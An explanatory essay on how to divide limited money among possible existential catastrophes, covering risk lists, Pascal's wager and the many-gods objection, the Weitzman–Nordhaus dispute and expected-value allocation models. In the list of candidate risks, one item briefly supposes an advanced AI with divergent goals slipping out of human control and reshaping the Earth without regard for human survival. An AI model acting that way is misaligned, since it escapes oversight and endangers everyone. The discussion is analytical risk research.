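# Choosing among many possible existential catastrophes under uncertainty

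## Many possible catastrophes and a limited budget

An existential catastrophe is an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy its long-term prospects. Researchers have described many possible causes, including nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody knows which of these, if any, will cause an existential catastrophe this century. Money, expertise and public attention are limited, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk has to decide how to divide them among the threats.

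*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), a paper from National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, criticizes the economics literature because most cost-benefit studies examine a single danger, such as AI or a pandemic, while humanity faces all of them at once. A study of one danger can show that spending on it is worthwhile, but not whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

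### The usual candidates

The list of possible catastrophes has changed with science and technology. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the fear of a comet destroying humanity to the poet Byron in the early nineteenth century. Scientists began to study global catastrophe seriously only after the Second World War, mainly because of nuclear weapons. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) ranked the deliberate misuse of self-replicating microscopic robots first among the sudden routes to extinction, and he included "something unforeseen" on the list.

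Current lists of catastrophic risks overlap but differ. A 2022 law in the U.S. Code gives as examples severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the study that this law requires, treats AI as the emerging technology and covers synthetic biology under pandemics. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) describes a different report, whose five dangers include biodiversity collapse but not natural pandemics or supervolcanoes.

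For most candidates the doubtful step is the one from a terrible event to an existential one. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviews the routes to extinction that researchers have proposed, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes routes that would leave survivors without a future worth the name. Between them they cover the usual list:

- Nuclear war: smoke from burning cities could dim the sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Climate modellers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough; the gloomier results run to more than five billion deaths after a war between Russia and the United States. The war becomes existential if the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation.
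- Natural pandemics: a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that sets out such a route, and thinks disease more plausible as one contributor among several.
- Engineered pandemics: a designed pathogen could have a long silent incubation, during which it infects most of humanity. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", organisms with reversed molecular handedness that would probably get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants.
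- Extreme climate change: warming could permanently shrink the population that the Earth can support, or set off further warming that emission cuts cannot stop. In one model, low clouds break up at very high levels of carbon dioxide and add another 8°C.
- Asteroids: an object ten kilometres across is the leading explanation for the mass extinction of 66 million years ago. A similar impact now could wreck ecosystems everywhere, though some scholars expect that some human groups would live through it.
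- Supervolcanoes: sulphur gases from an eruption larger than any in recorded history could chill the climate for years. Volcanologists doubt that one eruption could kill everyone.
- Advanced AI: a system with superhuman planning ability and goals that differ from human ones could slip out of control and alter the Earth's environment with no regard for human survival. Research leaders are split on whether this is a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war or highly unlikely. Greaves adds a route through people: a totalitarian regime that advanced technology makes permanent.

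The candidates also interact. A world reeling from nuclear war, ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, might lack the means to divert an asteroid.

### The basic terms

Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. The U.S. Code restricts the term to human extinction, but philosophers usually define it more broadly because, as Greaves explains, a permanent collapse or dictatorship could be about as bad as extinction, and a definition that excludes them misses much of what worries people in the field. Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would do severe damage worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover.

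How much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors depends on one's ethics. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second prevents all later generations from existing. People who agree with him will give much more weight to risks of extinction, while those who count mainly the people now alive will care nearly as much about a catastrophe with survivors and may divide the same budget quite differently.

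Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A programme that lowers the chance of a billion deaths from 2.0 to 1.9 per cent saves a million lives in expectation, although it will very probably make no difference. Marginal benefit is the good that the next unit of money or effort does. It differs from the average benefit per unit spent so far because of diminishing returns, which means that each further unit spent on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, compares this to picking fruit, which gets harder once the low branches are bare.

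A portfolio is a division of one budget among several dangers, and its owner judges that division as a whole. Hedging means giving up some expected gain on the most likely case to have some protection if another case occurs.

### Hedging without a payout

Both of those words come from finance, where they depend on conditions that existential risk does not meet. An airline worried about rising fuel prices can buy contracts that pay out when the oil price rises. It loses a little money in years when oil is cheap, gets through the year when oil is expensive, and then adjusts how many contracts it buys based on what happened.

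Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and dangerous machinery by suffering them repeatedly. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential catastrophes, because the first one would be permanent and leave no chance to learn from it. He also remarked in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because the winner could never get paid.

Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) makes the same point with a mathematical model of share prices. (AI agents wrote the model and its proofs from Chen's specification.) In the model, a household would lose much of its income if AI suddenly leapt ahead. It buys shares in AI companies, which would gain from the leap, and so pushes their price above that of other shares. The shares' advantage exists only if people survive, so it is multiplied by 1 − ξ in the price, where ξ is the chance that the leap ends in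 extinction. The premium therefore shrinks as ξ rises, and the market offers the least protection where extinction is most likely.

Caring about descendants does not remove the reason to discount the future for extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare two yearly risks: m, the chance that a given person dies, and M, the chance that humanity dies out. A purely selfish person discounts the future at a rate of roughly m + M, because either event would end their consumption. A person who cares about a whole line of descendants, in a family whose births just replace its deaths, discounts at M alone, because the line can outlast any one member but not humanity. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a higher M grow more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in anything long-term, including the prevention of extinction. This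 last step is weaker than the rest, because M is fixed in their derivation of the discount rates, whereas prevention is meant to lower it.

A hedge against extinction has to make extinction less likely, because there would be no survivors to help afterwards. Willis and colleagues list stores of food and medicine among the possible responses to nuclear war, but these help only if some people survive.

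### Four questions that people run together

"Which catastrophe should we worry about most?" can mean at least four things: which danger is most likely, which would be worst if it happened, which we can reduce most cheaply, and which already receives enough effort. The table gives figures for four invented dangers. In the loss column, 100 represents the loss of humanity's entire future.

| Invented danger | Chance this century | Loss if it happens | Fall in that chance from the next $100 million | Present yearly spending |
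|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.1 percentage points | $2 billion |
| B | 1% | 100 | 0.01 percentage points | $50 million |
| C | 5% | 1 | 0.5 percentage points | $300 million |
| D | 3% | 40 | under 0.0001 percentage points | $20 billion |

Of four possible catastrophes, A is the most likely, B would be the worst, and C would cost the least to make less likely. D already receives enough funding, since another $100 million would barely reduce the risk.

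D also has the largest expected loss (3 per cent of 40, or 1.2 units, against 1.0 for B and 0.2 for A). Someone who ranked dangers by probability times damage would therefore put D first and send the money where it does least. The value of spending the next $100 million on a danger is the fall in its chance multiplied by its loss. This is highest for B, at 0.01 units, against 0.005 for C. But if C's loss were 5 instead of 1, C would be well ahead, and nobody knows such figures for real dangers to within a factor of five.

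Much published disagreement comes from writers answering different questions. Bostrom (2013) grades a risk by its scope, severity and probability, which helps identify the most likely and the worst risks but leaves out cost. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, considers how much effort is already under way. He fears climate change less than the dangers that nobody is watching, and cites Covid-19, which followed years of little concern about pandemics. His point about neglect is fair, but heavy attention to a problem does not prove that further work on it would be wasted. Knowing about a danger also does not mean that we can reduce it. The geological evidence that supereruptions occur is clear, but Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent one.

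Advisers have tried to combine these questions in one scheme. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* rates problems by scale, neglectedness, solvability and personal fit. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* later defined solvability as the percentage of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it. This is between 10 and 100 per cent where progress is easy and perhaps 1 per cent where it is slow. The percentage means little without the amount already spent, because doubling the effort on B in the table costs $50 million a year and doubling it on D costs $20 billion.

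### Who is deciding

The right division also depends on how much the decision-maker has to allocate relative to the size of the problem. A citizen has attention, a vote and perhaps a career, and few citizens need a portfolio in any strict sense. A career is hard to divide because expertise takes years to build, but keeping up with the news about a second or third danger takes only an occasional evening.

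A donor's gift is usually too small to change the order of priorities. Econlib (2008) reports the economist Steven Landsburg's argument that a rational altruist will give to only one charity, because the cause that most deserved the first dollar still most deserves the last unless the donor is extremely rich and extremely generous. The argument applies to donors who care about results and have settled on a ranking. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists reasons to split gifts anyway, including that new evidence may change the donor's mind about where money works best.

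A foundation's spending can be large enough to change how causes rank. According to the Taiwanese paper, the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. A gift of $5,000 would have raised that total by 0.01% and left the field's other opportunities unchanged. A foundation with $50 million would have doubled the total and used up many of the best opportunities, so it would have had good reason to consider the second-best cause before spending it all.

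Governments can do things that no donor can, such as cut arsenals and emissions, regulate laboratories, and order vaccines for a whole population. They also act on behalf of citizens who disagree about what matters, and they cannot assume that someone else will cover a danger they drop, since protection against extinction is a global public good that markets tend to undersupply. Willis and colleagues advise governments to develop plans and strategies where the evidence about a danger is adequate, and to pursue research where it is not. A government that followed this advice could maintain a small research programme on a poorly understood danger without yet paying for full protection against it.

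Any of these decision-makers can err in two opposite ways. They can stake everything on one hypothesis about how the catastrophe will happen, leaving themselves unprotected against others, or spread their concern so thinly that nothing gets done. Bostrom warned in 2013 against frittering away altruism on many pleasant but ineffective projects. He was writing about ordinary charity, but the same can happen when people face a long list of possible catastrophes. Many precautions do nothing below a certain size, so a budget split into twenty equal parts may pay for twenty reports but no vaccine factory.

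## Philosophical arguments that rival catastrophes weaken the case for attending to one

A long list of possible catastrophes makes it hard to divide a budget among them. Some philosophers and economists go further and argue that if countless disasters are possible, the mere possibility of one of them is no reason to act. Their argument descends from an objection to Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God.

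### Pascal's wager and the many gods

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who cannot tell whether God exists should bet that he does. Believers give up little, and if God exists they gain an eternity of happiness. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers set out the bet as a table, in which "finite" stands for the ordinary pleasures and losses of a life.

| | God exists | God does not exist | Expected value |
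|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Do not believe | −∞ | finite | −∞ |

Any chance above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity. The bet therefore has the same expected value whether someone thinks the chance that God exists is one in two or one in a trillion.

The many-gods objection is that the table leaves out the other gods. Suppose that gods A and B each reward only their own followers and send everyone else to hell.

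| | A exists | B exists | Neither exists | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | ∞ | −∞ | finite | ∞ − ∞ |
| Follow B | −∞ | ∞ | finite | ∞ − ∞ |
| Follow neither | −∞ | −∞ | finite | −∞ |

The sum ∞ − ∞ is undefined, so nobody can use the table to choose between A and B. Unbelief still ranks last. The philosophers Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober imagined undiscovered laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers eternal pain. Adding a column for that possibility makes all three rows come to ∞ − ∞, so unbelief no longer ranks last.

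Infinite stakes are a problem for Pascal's wager even when only one god is considered. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) repeats an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which someone ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger. That person might still come to believe one day, and multiplying this small chance by an infinite reward gives going out for a hamburger an infinite expected value, just as wagering has.

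### Manson's catastrophe principle

Neil Manson used the many-gods objection against a form of the precautionary principle, the rule that it is better to be safe than sorry about health and the environment. Turner and Hartzell summarise his 2002 analysis in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). Every version of the rule specifies a type of harm (the damage condition), how much anyone must know about the link between an activity and that harm (the knowledge condition), and a remedy. In Manson's "catastrophe principle", the harm is catastrophic and the link to the activity need only be possible. Anyone who accepts this principle must apply the remedy whenever an activity might, for all anyone knows, end in catastrophe.

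The remedy might end in catastrophe too. In an example Rendall takes from Manson, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which brings militarist regimes to power, which then start a nuclear war. This is unlikely, but under the principle it only has to be possible. A government that followed the principle would therefore have to both cut emissions and not cut them.

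The obvious fix is to require some evidence before calling something a threat. Turner and Hartzell doubt that this helps much, because nobody has said how much evidence is enough. Too low a threshold would make every activity a threat, while too high a threshold would exclude the uncertain cases the rule was meant to cover. This objection is fair against a rule that regulators must apply word for word, but it has less force against someone who gives stronger evidence more weight and so doesn't need a threshold.

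Manson's objection also needs a rival catastrophe that the remedy would bring about, and most of the usual existential dangers don't meet that condition. Worshipping one god could provoke a jealous rival, but stockpiling vaccines does not make an asteroid strike more likely. Pandemics and asteroids do compete for money and attention, which is a reason to compare them. Some remedies do increase another danger, as when research on dangerous pathogens helps vaccine makers but also risks a leak, but these have to be identified case by case.

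Rendall separates two objections to this kind of reasoning. The indeterminacy objection is that the principle recommends every action and its opposite, and the paralysis objection is that it requires endless precautions. Indeterminacy arises only when remedies conflict, but paralysis could arise without any conflict, since ten dangers with harmless remedies could still use up all of a society's resources. Paralysis here means a requirement that nobody could meet. Whether long lists of dangers actually stop people from acting is a separate, psychological question.

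### Nordhaus and the sea of anxiety

The best-known version of the paralysis charge comes from a dispute between the economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns dangers with a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the size of the loss grows. If the value of another unit of consumption also rises without limit as people approach having nothing, the expected loss is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

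Weitzman (2009) applied the idea to global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there would be a roughly 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a roughly 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

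Nordhaus replied that climate change is one of many possible catastrophes. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* quotes his list, which includes biotechnology, asteroids, rogue weeds, alien invaders and "enslavement by advanced robots". All of these are deeply uncertain, some perhaps more so than climate change, which at least involves some well-understood physical constants. Nordhaus thought that anyone who accepted the theorem would have to accept it for the whole list and would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety".

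Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, we should pay whether the chance of a collision is one in ten billion or 1 divided by a number with a million zeros. But real societies accept a tiny chance of catastrophe when removing it would be ruinous.

Nordhaus also worked out when the expected value of another unit of consumption becomes infinite. Let c be consumption, and let the probability density of c near zero be proportional to c^k, so that a small k means a fat tail. Let the value of one more unit of consumption be c^−α, so that a large α means that losses hurt much more as people grow poorer. The expected value of another unit then depends on the integral of c^(k−α) down to zero, which is infinite if α is at least k + 1. Nordhaus used falls in output across 188 countries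 between 1950 and 2007 to estimate that α would have to be 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally observe. This evidence is indirect, since national slumps are a poor guide to a global collapse and the data include no extinctions.

Weitzman (2009) replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that the danger from climate change had a physical basis and did not come only from the mathematics. Carbon dioxide had stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years but had since risen to 385. Further warming could release methane from permafrost and the seabed, causing more warming. This is the right kind of reply to a list of rival catastrophes because it gives a reason to take climate change more seriously than an alien invasion.

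Weitzman's original paper ends by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as economists put a value on preventing one death, so his argument does not need an infinite one. Nordhaus found no proven case of Weitzman's theorem at work, but he thought that asteroids, earthquakes and robots gave good reason to study extreme events carefully. He did not conclude that the dangers on his list cancel one another.

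### Munthe's black hole

The philosopher Christian Munthe asks what could limit the resources we owe to an existential danger. Regulators who license a drug never know everything about it. At some point a decision matters more than further certainty, so they stop testing, and a somewhat arbitrary rule about when to stop works well enough. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) argues that such a rule can't be defended this way when humanity's survival is at stake, because nothing seems to matter more than making sure. He concludes that each danger would then pull in all available time and money, like a black hole.

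Munthe had earlier asked, in a blog post, why people who argue this way are not all attending mass to insure themselves against hell. The mathematician Olle Häggström answered that rival religions undercut one another, that religious doctrines have much weaker support than existential dangers do, and that he wanted only a moderate amount of research. Munthe rejects all three replies. He says that if the number of rival gods defeats Pascal's argument, the number of imaginable catastrophes defeats Häggström's too. He argues that a demand for better evidence needs a threshold, and that to set one we must already know how much effort an unclear danger deserves. He also thinks moderation needs a justification when the stakes are so high.

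The comparison with rival gods is doubtful, since developing vaccines does not make an asteroid strike more likely. The other two points are harder to answer. Munthe offers two possible limits, though he does not say where either should lie. One is to identify an option that is "good enough" by some absolute standard, after which further precaution becomes much harder to justify. By such a standard, humanity need not give up clean drinking water to pay for an eventual escape to other stars. The other is to fix end points and exit points before a project starts. Munthe slightly prefers this second limit because, in practice, people are reluctant to begin a vast project without a plan and to stop one they have begun.

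The existence of other dangers partly answers Munthe's question. Money spent on asteroids cannot be spent on pandemics, and because of diminishing returns, the next dollar would do more good elsewhere long before asteroids had taken the whole budget. This limits how much should be spent on any one danger, but Munthe's question remains open for the total spent on all of them at the expense of schools and hospitals.

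### Why probabilities still count

Jackson and Rogers agree that the many-gods objection exposes a real fault in Pascal's table, but they call the fault formal rather than substantive. They imagine two equally pleasant, endless heavens. Choosing the first gives a 0.000001 chance of getting in, and choosing the second gives a 0.999999 chance. Anyone would choose the second, but expected value can't rank it higher because both choices have infinite expected value.

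Their solution is to calculate each option's value over longer and longer finite periods and find the ratio the values approach. In their example, a fictional man called Peter divides his belief among eight worldviews. Over one year, atheism is the best choice because he gives it a probability of 0.5. Over an endless afterlife, the best choice is a religion to which he gives a probability of only 0.03, because its hell is worse than those of other religions he finds equally likely. The values of the eight options approach the ratio 2:2:2:2:4:4:5:3. The example is artificial, but it shows that options with infinite stakes need not tie, and that the best choice need not be the most likely hypothesis.

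A critic of Pascal's Wager can always invent more gods. Jackson and Rogers reply that every decision involves infinitely many possible states of the world, and that people leave most of them out of any decision table they draw. Franklin makes a related point in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, where he says that safety engineers at nuclear power plants, unlike philosophers, are not free to invent gods with strange motives. Neither point settles which possibilities to include in the table, but the problem is not unique to existential risk.

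Rendall's defence of betting on disaster is simpler, because he treats the loss of humanity as enormous but finite, so probabilities still matter. High emissions and emission cuts could both conceivably impoverish the world permanently, but high emissions are much more likely to do so.

He adds that we should not simply act on the theory we find most plausible, and illustrates this with fire insurance. A policy costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 to the owner if the house burned down. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at one in 10,000, and another puts it at one in 1,000. The owner thinks the first adviser is 60 per cent likely to be right and the second 40 per cent. On the first adviser's figure alone, the policy is worth $50 a year, and the owner should refuse it. Weighting both figures gives a chance of 0.00046 and a value of about $230, so the owner should buy it.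 The less credible estimate changes the decision because wrongly ignoring it would be so costly.

To avoid paralysis, Rendall restricts the argument to dangers with a well-supported causal mechanism. He names climate change and nuclear war, and thinks there are few others for now, though technology may add more. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, he would forbid apocalyptic gambles outright, without a new calculation each time. That rule may work for a single reckless project, but it is little help to a government that must divide one budget between nuclear war and pandemics, because the government cannot eliminate either risk.

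### When rivals cancel

Two rival catastrophes cancel only if their probabilities and stakes balance. Suppose a danger has a one in 100 chance of ending humanity this century, and a remedy would halve that chance. A critic objects that the remedy has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a different and equally bad catastrophe. The remedy removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.01, for a net reduction of 0.49 points. The objection therefore weakens the case for acting by only one fiftieth. To cancel the case entirely, the rival catastrophe would have to be 50 times as likely or 50 times as bad. If we call both losses infinite, the comparison becomes ∞ − ∞, and the difference between the probabilities no longer affects the result.

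The objection is stronger if the critic can name many rival catastrophes. If the remedy could set off any of a hundred separate catastrophes, each with a chance of one in 10,000, it would add about one percentage point of risk, twice what it removes. Together, many small risks can therefore outweigh a large one. But the critic would have to show that the remedy could cause that many catastrophes, and that doing nothing could not cause just as many.

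If the rival is instead a separate danger that competes for the same grant, the two dangers don't cancel out, and the choice between them depends on how much the grant would reduce each risk. Cutting the one in 10,000 risk by a fifth does twice as much good as cutting the one in 100 risk by a thousandth.

Even if we can tell a story in which each of two choices leads to catastrophe, it does not follow that the stories are equally likely. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour uses a comic dialogue about choosing between two grocery shops to test the idea that unknown odds must be equal. On the way to one shop, a driver might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a treaty against nuclear war. The other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in a rash mood.

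This weakens the charge of indeterminacy but revives that of paralysis. If the odds are never quite equal, the slightest hunch about extinction could determine where people buy their groceries. Earlier in the dialogue, a stranger claims that a £2 pint of beer will save humanity from a plague. His victim puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion. The victim pays because, with ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint would save ten lives in expectation.

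### How small a chance is too small

Philosophers call a gamble Pascalian when the case for taking it rests on a tiny chance of a vast prize. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson review attempts to avoid such gambles by treating very small probabilities as zero. But someone who follows this rule may accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. The rule's results also depend on how one divides up a risk, since crossing the road once without looking is very unlikely to kill anyone, but a lifetime of doing so is dangerous. Yet without such a rule, a large enough prize, however unlikely, will outweigh any certain good. Hájek and Jackson leave the question open.

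There is no agreed point at which a probability becomes small enough to raise the worry, but ordinary practice gives a rough idea. Homeowners insure against fires with odds like those in Rendall's example, and airlines train pilots for emergencies that most of them will never face. During the development of the atomic bomb, the physicist Arthur Compton took seriously a chance of around three in a million that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Rendall thinks he was right to. One in a million is therefore a cautious threshold, since people commonly consider it prudent to take precautions against risks at least that large. For smaller probabilities, much depends on the evidence behind the estimate. Astronomers can support a very small probability of an asteroid impact with craters and surveys of the sky, whereas the stranger in the pub offers no evidence beyond his word.

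Risks of one in 100 or one in 1,000 are far too large to count as Pascalian. Even a one-in-1,000 catastrophe is a trillion times more likely than the stranger's story that a pint of beer will save humanity. A single donor's chance of preventing the catastrophe may be far smaller, but so is a single voter's chance of deciding an election, and few people call voting Pascalian.

The many-gods objection defeats appeals to bare possibility. The fact that something might kill everyone cannot justify a policy by itself, because the alternative might kill everyone too. But the objection does not apply to someone who gives one danger a 1 in 100 chance based on a known mechanism, and its rival a 1 in 10,000 chance based on a story. These estimates may be poor, as many estimates of existential risk are, but a critic has to show what is wrong with them or produce a rival with similarly strong evidence.

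## Expected-value models of when to concentrate and when to spread

Someone who has estimated the probability of each danger still has to decide how to divide money among them. The simplest model treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad, since after one has happened it matters much less which others would have followed. The aim is then to maximise the chance that none happens.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

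Let r₁ be the chance that the first danger ends in an existential catastrophe this century, r₂ the chance for the second, and so on. If the dangers are independent, humanity's chance S of surviving all n of them is

S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Money spent on a danger lowers its r. If a project lowers r₁ by d, then S rises by d × S/(1 − r₁). The divisor shrinks as r₁ grows, so the same absolute reduction raises S most when applied to the largest danger. This is because preventing one catastrophe helps only if humanity also survives the others, and humanity is most likely to survive the others when the largest danger is not among them.

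Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of averting one danger and a 90% chance of averting each of two others. Its chance of surviving all three is 64.8%. Reducing the risk from one of the smaller dangers by ten percentage points raises this to 72%, while reducing the largest risk by the same amount raises it to 72.9%.

When survival is unlikely, a small increase in the chance of surviving the deadlier catastrophe can help more than a much larger increase for the other. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, imagine two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%.

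Few people think humanity's prospects are that bad, and the effect shrinks as the prospects improve. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga calculated that with survival chances of 90% and 99%, a small reduction in the larger danger is worth 10% more than an equal reduction in the smaller one. Estimates of existential risk have errors far larger than 10%. When every danger is below about 10%, adding the risks instead of multiplying the chances of survival introduces little error.

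A more important advantage of working on large dangers is that there is more risk to remove. Many projects reduce a risk by some fraction, and halving a 20% risk removes as many percentage points as eliminating a 10% risk.

### Ten billion dollars and two dangers

If two dangers stand at 10% and 1%, and each $1 billion spent on either one halves its remaining risk, then spending $x billion on the first and $y billion on the second leaves risks of 10% × 2^−x and 1% × 2^−y. Each dollar removes the same fraction of either danger, so the next dollar always reduces risk most when spent on whichever danger is currently larger.

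The larger danger should therefore get all the money until it falls to 1%. That takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, halvings and costs about $3.3 billion. The two dangers are then equal, and the funder should split any further money evenly between them. Of a $10 billion budget, about $6.7 billion goes to the larger danger and $3.3 billion to the smaller. The table compares this with other ways of spending the same sum.

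| Division of $10 billion | Larger danger afterwards | Smaller danger afterwards | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the larger | 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% |
| In proportion to the original risks ($9.1 billion and $0.9 billion) | 0.02% | 0.53% | 0.55% |
| Equal shares | 0.31% | 0.03% | 0.34% |
| $6.7 billion and $3.3 billion | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.20% |

If each $100 million instead halves the smaller danger, and the other numbers stay the same, the first $1 million spent on either danger removes about 0.007 percentage points of risk, so it is best to split the money from the start. Of a $1 billion budget, about $91 million now goes to the smaller danger, which previously received nothing. If we multiply the chances of survival instead of adding the risks, about the first $120 million goes to the larger danger before any goes to the smaller.

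With $10 billion to spend, however, the smaller danger gets only about $0.9 billion, down from $3.3 billion. A danger that is cheap to reduce should get money earlier but needs less in total. If $50 million were enough to halve the smaller danger, it should receive the first $50 million, despite being ten times less likely. In this model, the next dollar should go to the danger with the highest ratio of remaining risk to the cost of halving it, which is not always the most probable danger.

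### How quickly returns diminish

The best way to divide the budget also depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. In the next table, the dangers are still 10% and 1%, the budget is still $10 billion, and a given sum is assumed to remove the same fraction of either danger.

| What the money buys | Larger danger's share of the budget |
|---|---|
| The same reduction for every dollar | 100% |
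| A reduction proportional to the square root of spending | 99% |
| The same reduction for every doubling of spending | 91% |
| Half of the remaining risk for every $1 billion | 67% |

In the last three cases, the best division makes the last dollar spent on each danger reduce risk by the same amount. When every doubling of spending buys the same reduction, returns are logarithmic. The reduction from the last of x dollars spent on a danger with risk r is then proportional to r/x, so each danger should get money in proportion to its risk. With square-root returns, that reduction is proportional to r/√x, so the shares should be proportional to r², which here means 100 to 1.

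Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that logarithmic returns are a good default for a field with many different problems. If as many problems cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as cost $10 million to $100 million, each tenfold rise in spending solves about the same number. One of his examples is new drugs in the United States, where approvals grew at a roughly steady rate while research spending grew exponentially. He notes that the pattern breaks down in very young or nearly exhausted fields, and cites a study of leading scientists that found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in new ones. Much of the work on existential risk is new, so the best division of money among risks may be closer to the concentrated end of the table. But counts of drugs and scientists are only indirect evidence of how fast spending reduces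 extinction risk.

Similar models exist for ordinary emergencies. In *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events*, Akbari and MacKenzie (2025) choose among 52 projects to protect the state of Iowa against 16 hazards. Each project multiplies a hazard's probability, or the damage it does, by a number between 0 and 1, so two projects that each halve a hazard's probability together reduce it to a quarter. Because Iowa would survive a disaster such as a flood, the model adds up expected losses rather than multiplying chances of survival.

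In Akbari and MacKenzie's figures, probability is a poor guide to priority. A severe outbreak of human disease has a yearly chance of about 1% and a tornado disaster has one of 64%, but the outbreak accounts for over a hundred times as many expected deaths. They could base many of their estimates on past events, such as nine severe winter storms in 44 years, but there is no comparable record for existential catastrophes.

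### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues worked out the best way to divide money among dangers when each dollar spent on a given danger reduces its risk by the same amount. For each danger, they divide the current chance of surviving it by how much a given sum would raise that chance. Money goes first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, both dangers receive money.

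In their example with survival chances of 4% and 40%, suppose the whole budget could raise either the first to 9% or the second to 80%. The ratios of current survival chance to possible gain are 4/5 and 40/40, or 0.8 and 1. The best plan then gives 60% of the budget to the first danger and 40% to the second, which raises the overall chance of survival to 3.9%. Spreading is no longer best with higher survival chances, such as 90% and 99%, if the budget could add five points to the first or half a point to the second. The ratios are then 18 and 198, and all the money goes to the first danger.

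The researchers then asked 783 American adults to divide an imaginary $100 million among three dangers. The participants correctly favoured dangers that were easy to reduce, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. Two more groups, totalling 1,289 people, did no better when the instructions emphasised survival, even though one group was also shown the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each danger.

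Survival chances in these tasks ranged from 1% to 99%, and participants were told that returns did not diminish. Returns usually diminish in practice, so a habit of spreading money evenly may do less harm outside the experiment.

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment in which spending on risk reduction had diminishing returns. Participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of an "extinction" that wiped out their bonus and ended their earnings. Each small payment halved that round's chance of extinction. Participants paid too much to reduce the small risks and too little to reduce the large ones, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. However, each round had only one risk, so participants never had to choose between different risks.

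### What ignorance changes

Suppose we are sure that one danger has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, while another is equally likely to have a 0% or 20% chance. Halving the first risk removes five percentage points. Halving the second removes either zero or ten, which also averages five. A risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about expected value, has no reason to prefer one to the other. When our errors about different dangers are independent, the expected chance of survival depends only on the mean probability of each, so uncertainty about the probabilities does not by itself justify spreading effort across dangers.

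For someone who knows nothing that distinguishes the dangers, splitting a budget equally among them makes sense because of diminishing returns. If every dollar bought the same reduction in risk, putting the whole budget on one danger chosen at random would be just as good.

Ignorance about a problem's difficulty, by contrast, can create diminishing returns. Suppose money could solve a problem completely, at a cost equally likely to be $1 million, $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion. The first $1 million buys a 25% chance of success, but the next 25 percentage points cost another $9 million, and the 25 after that another $90 million. A funder facing several such problems should put some money into each before putting a lot into any one.

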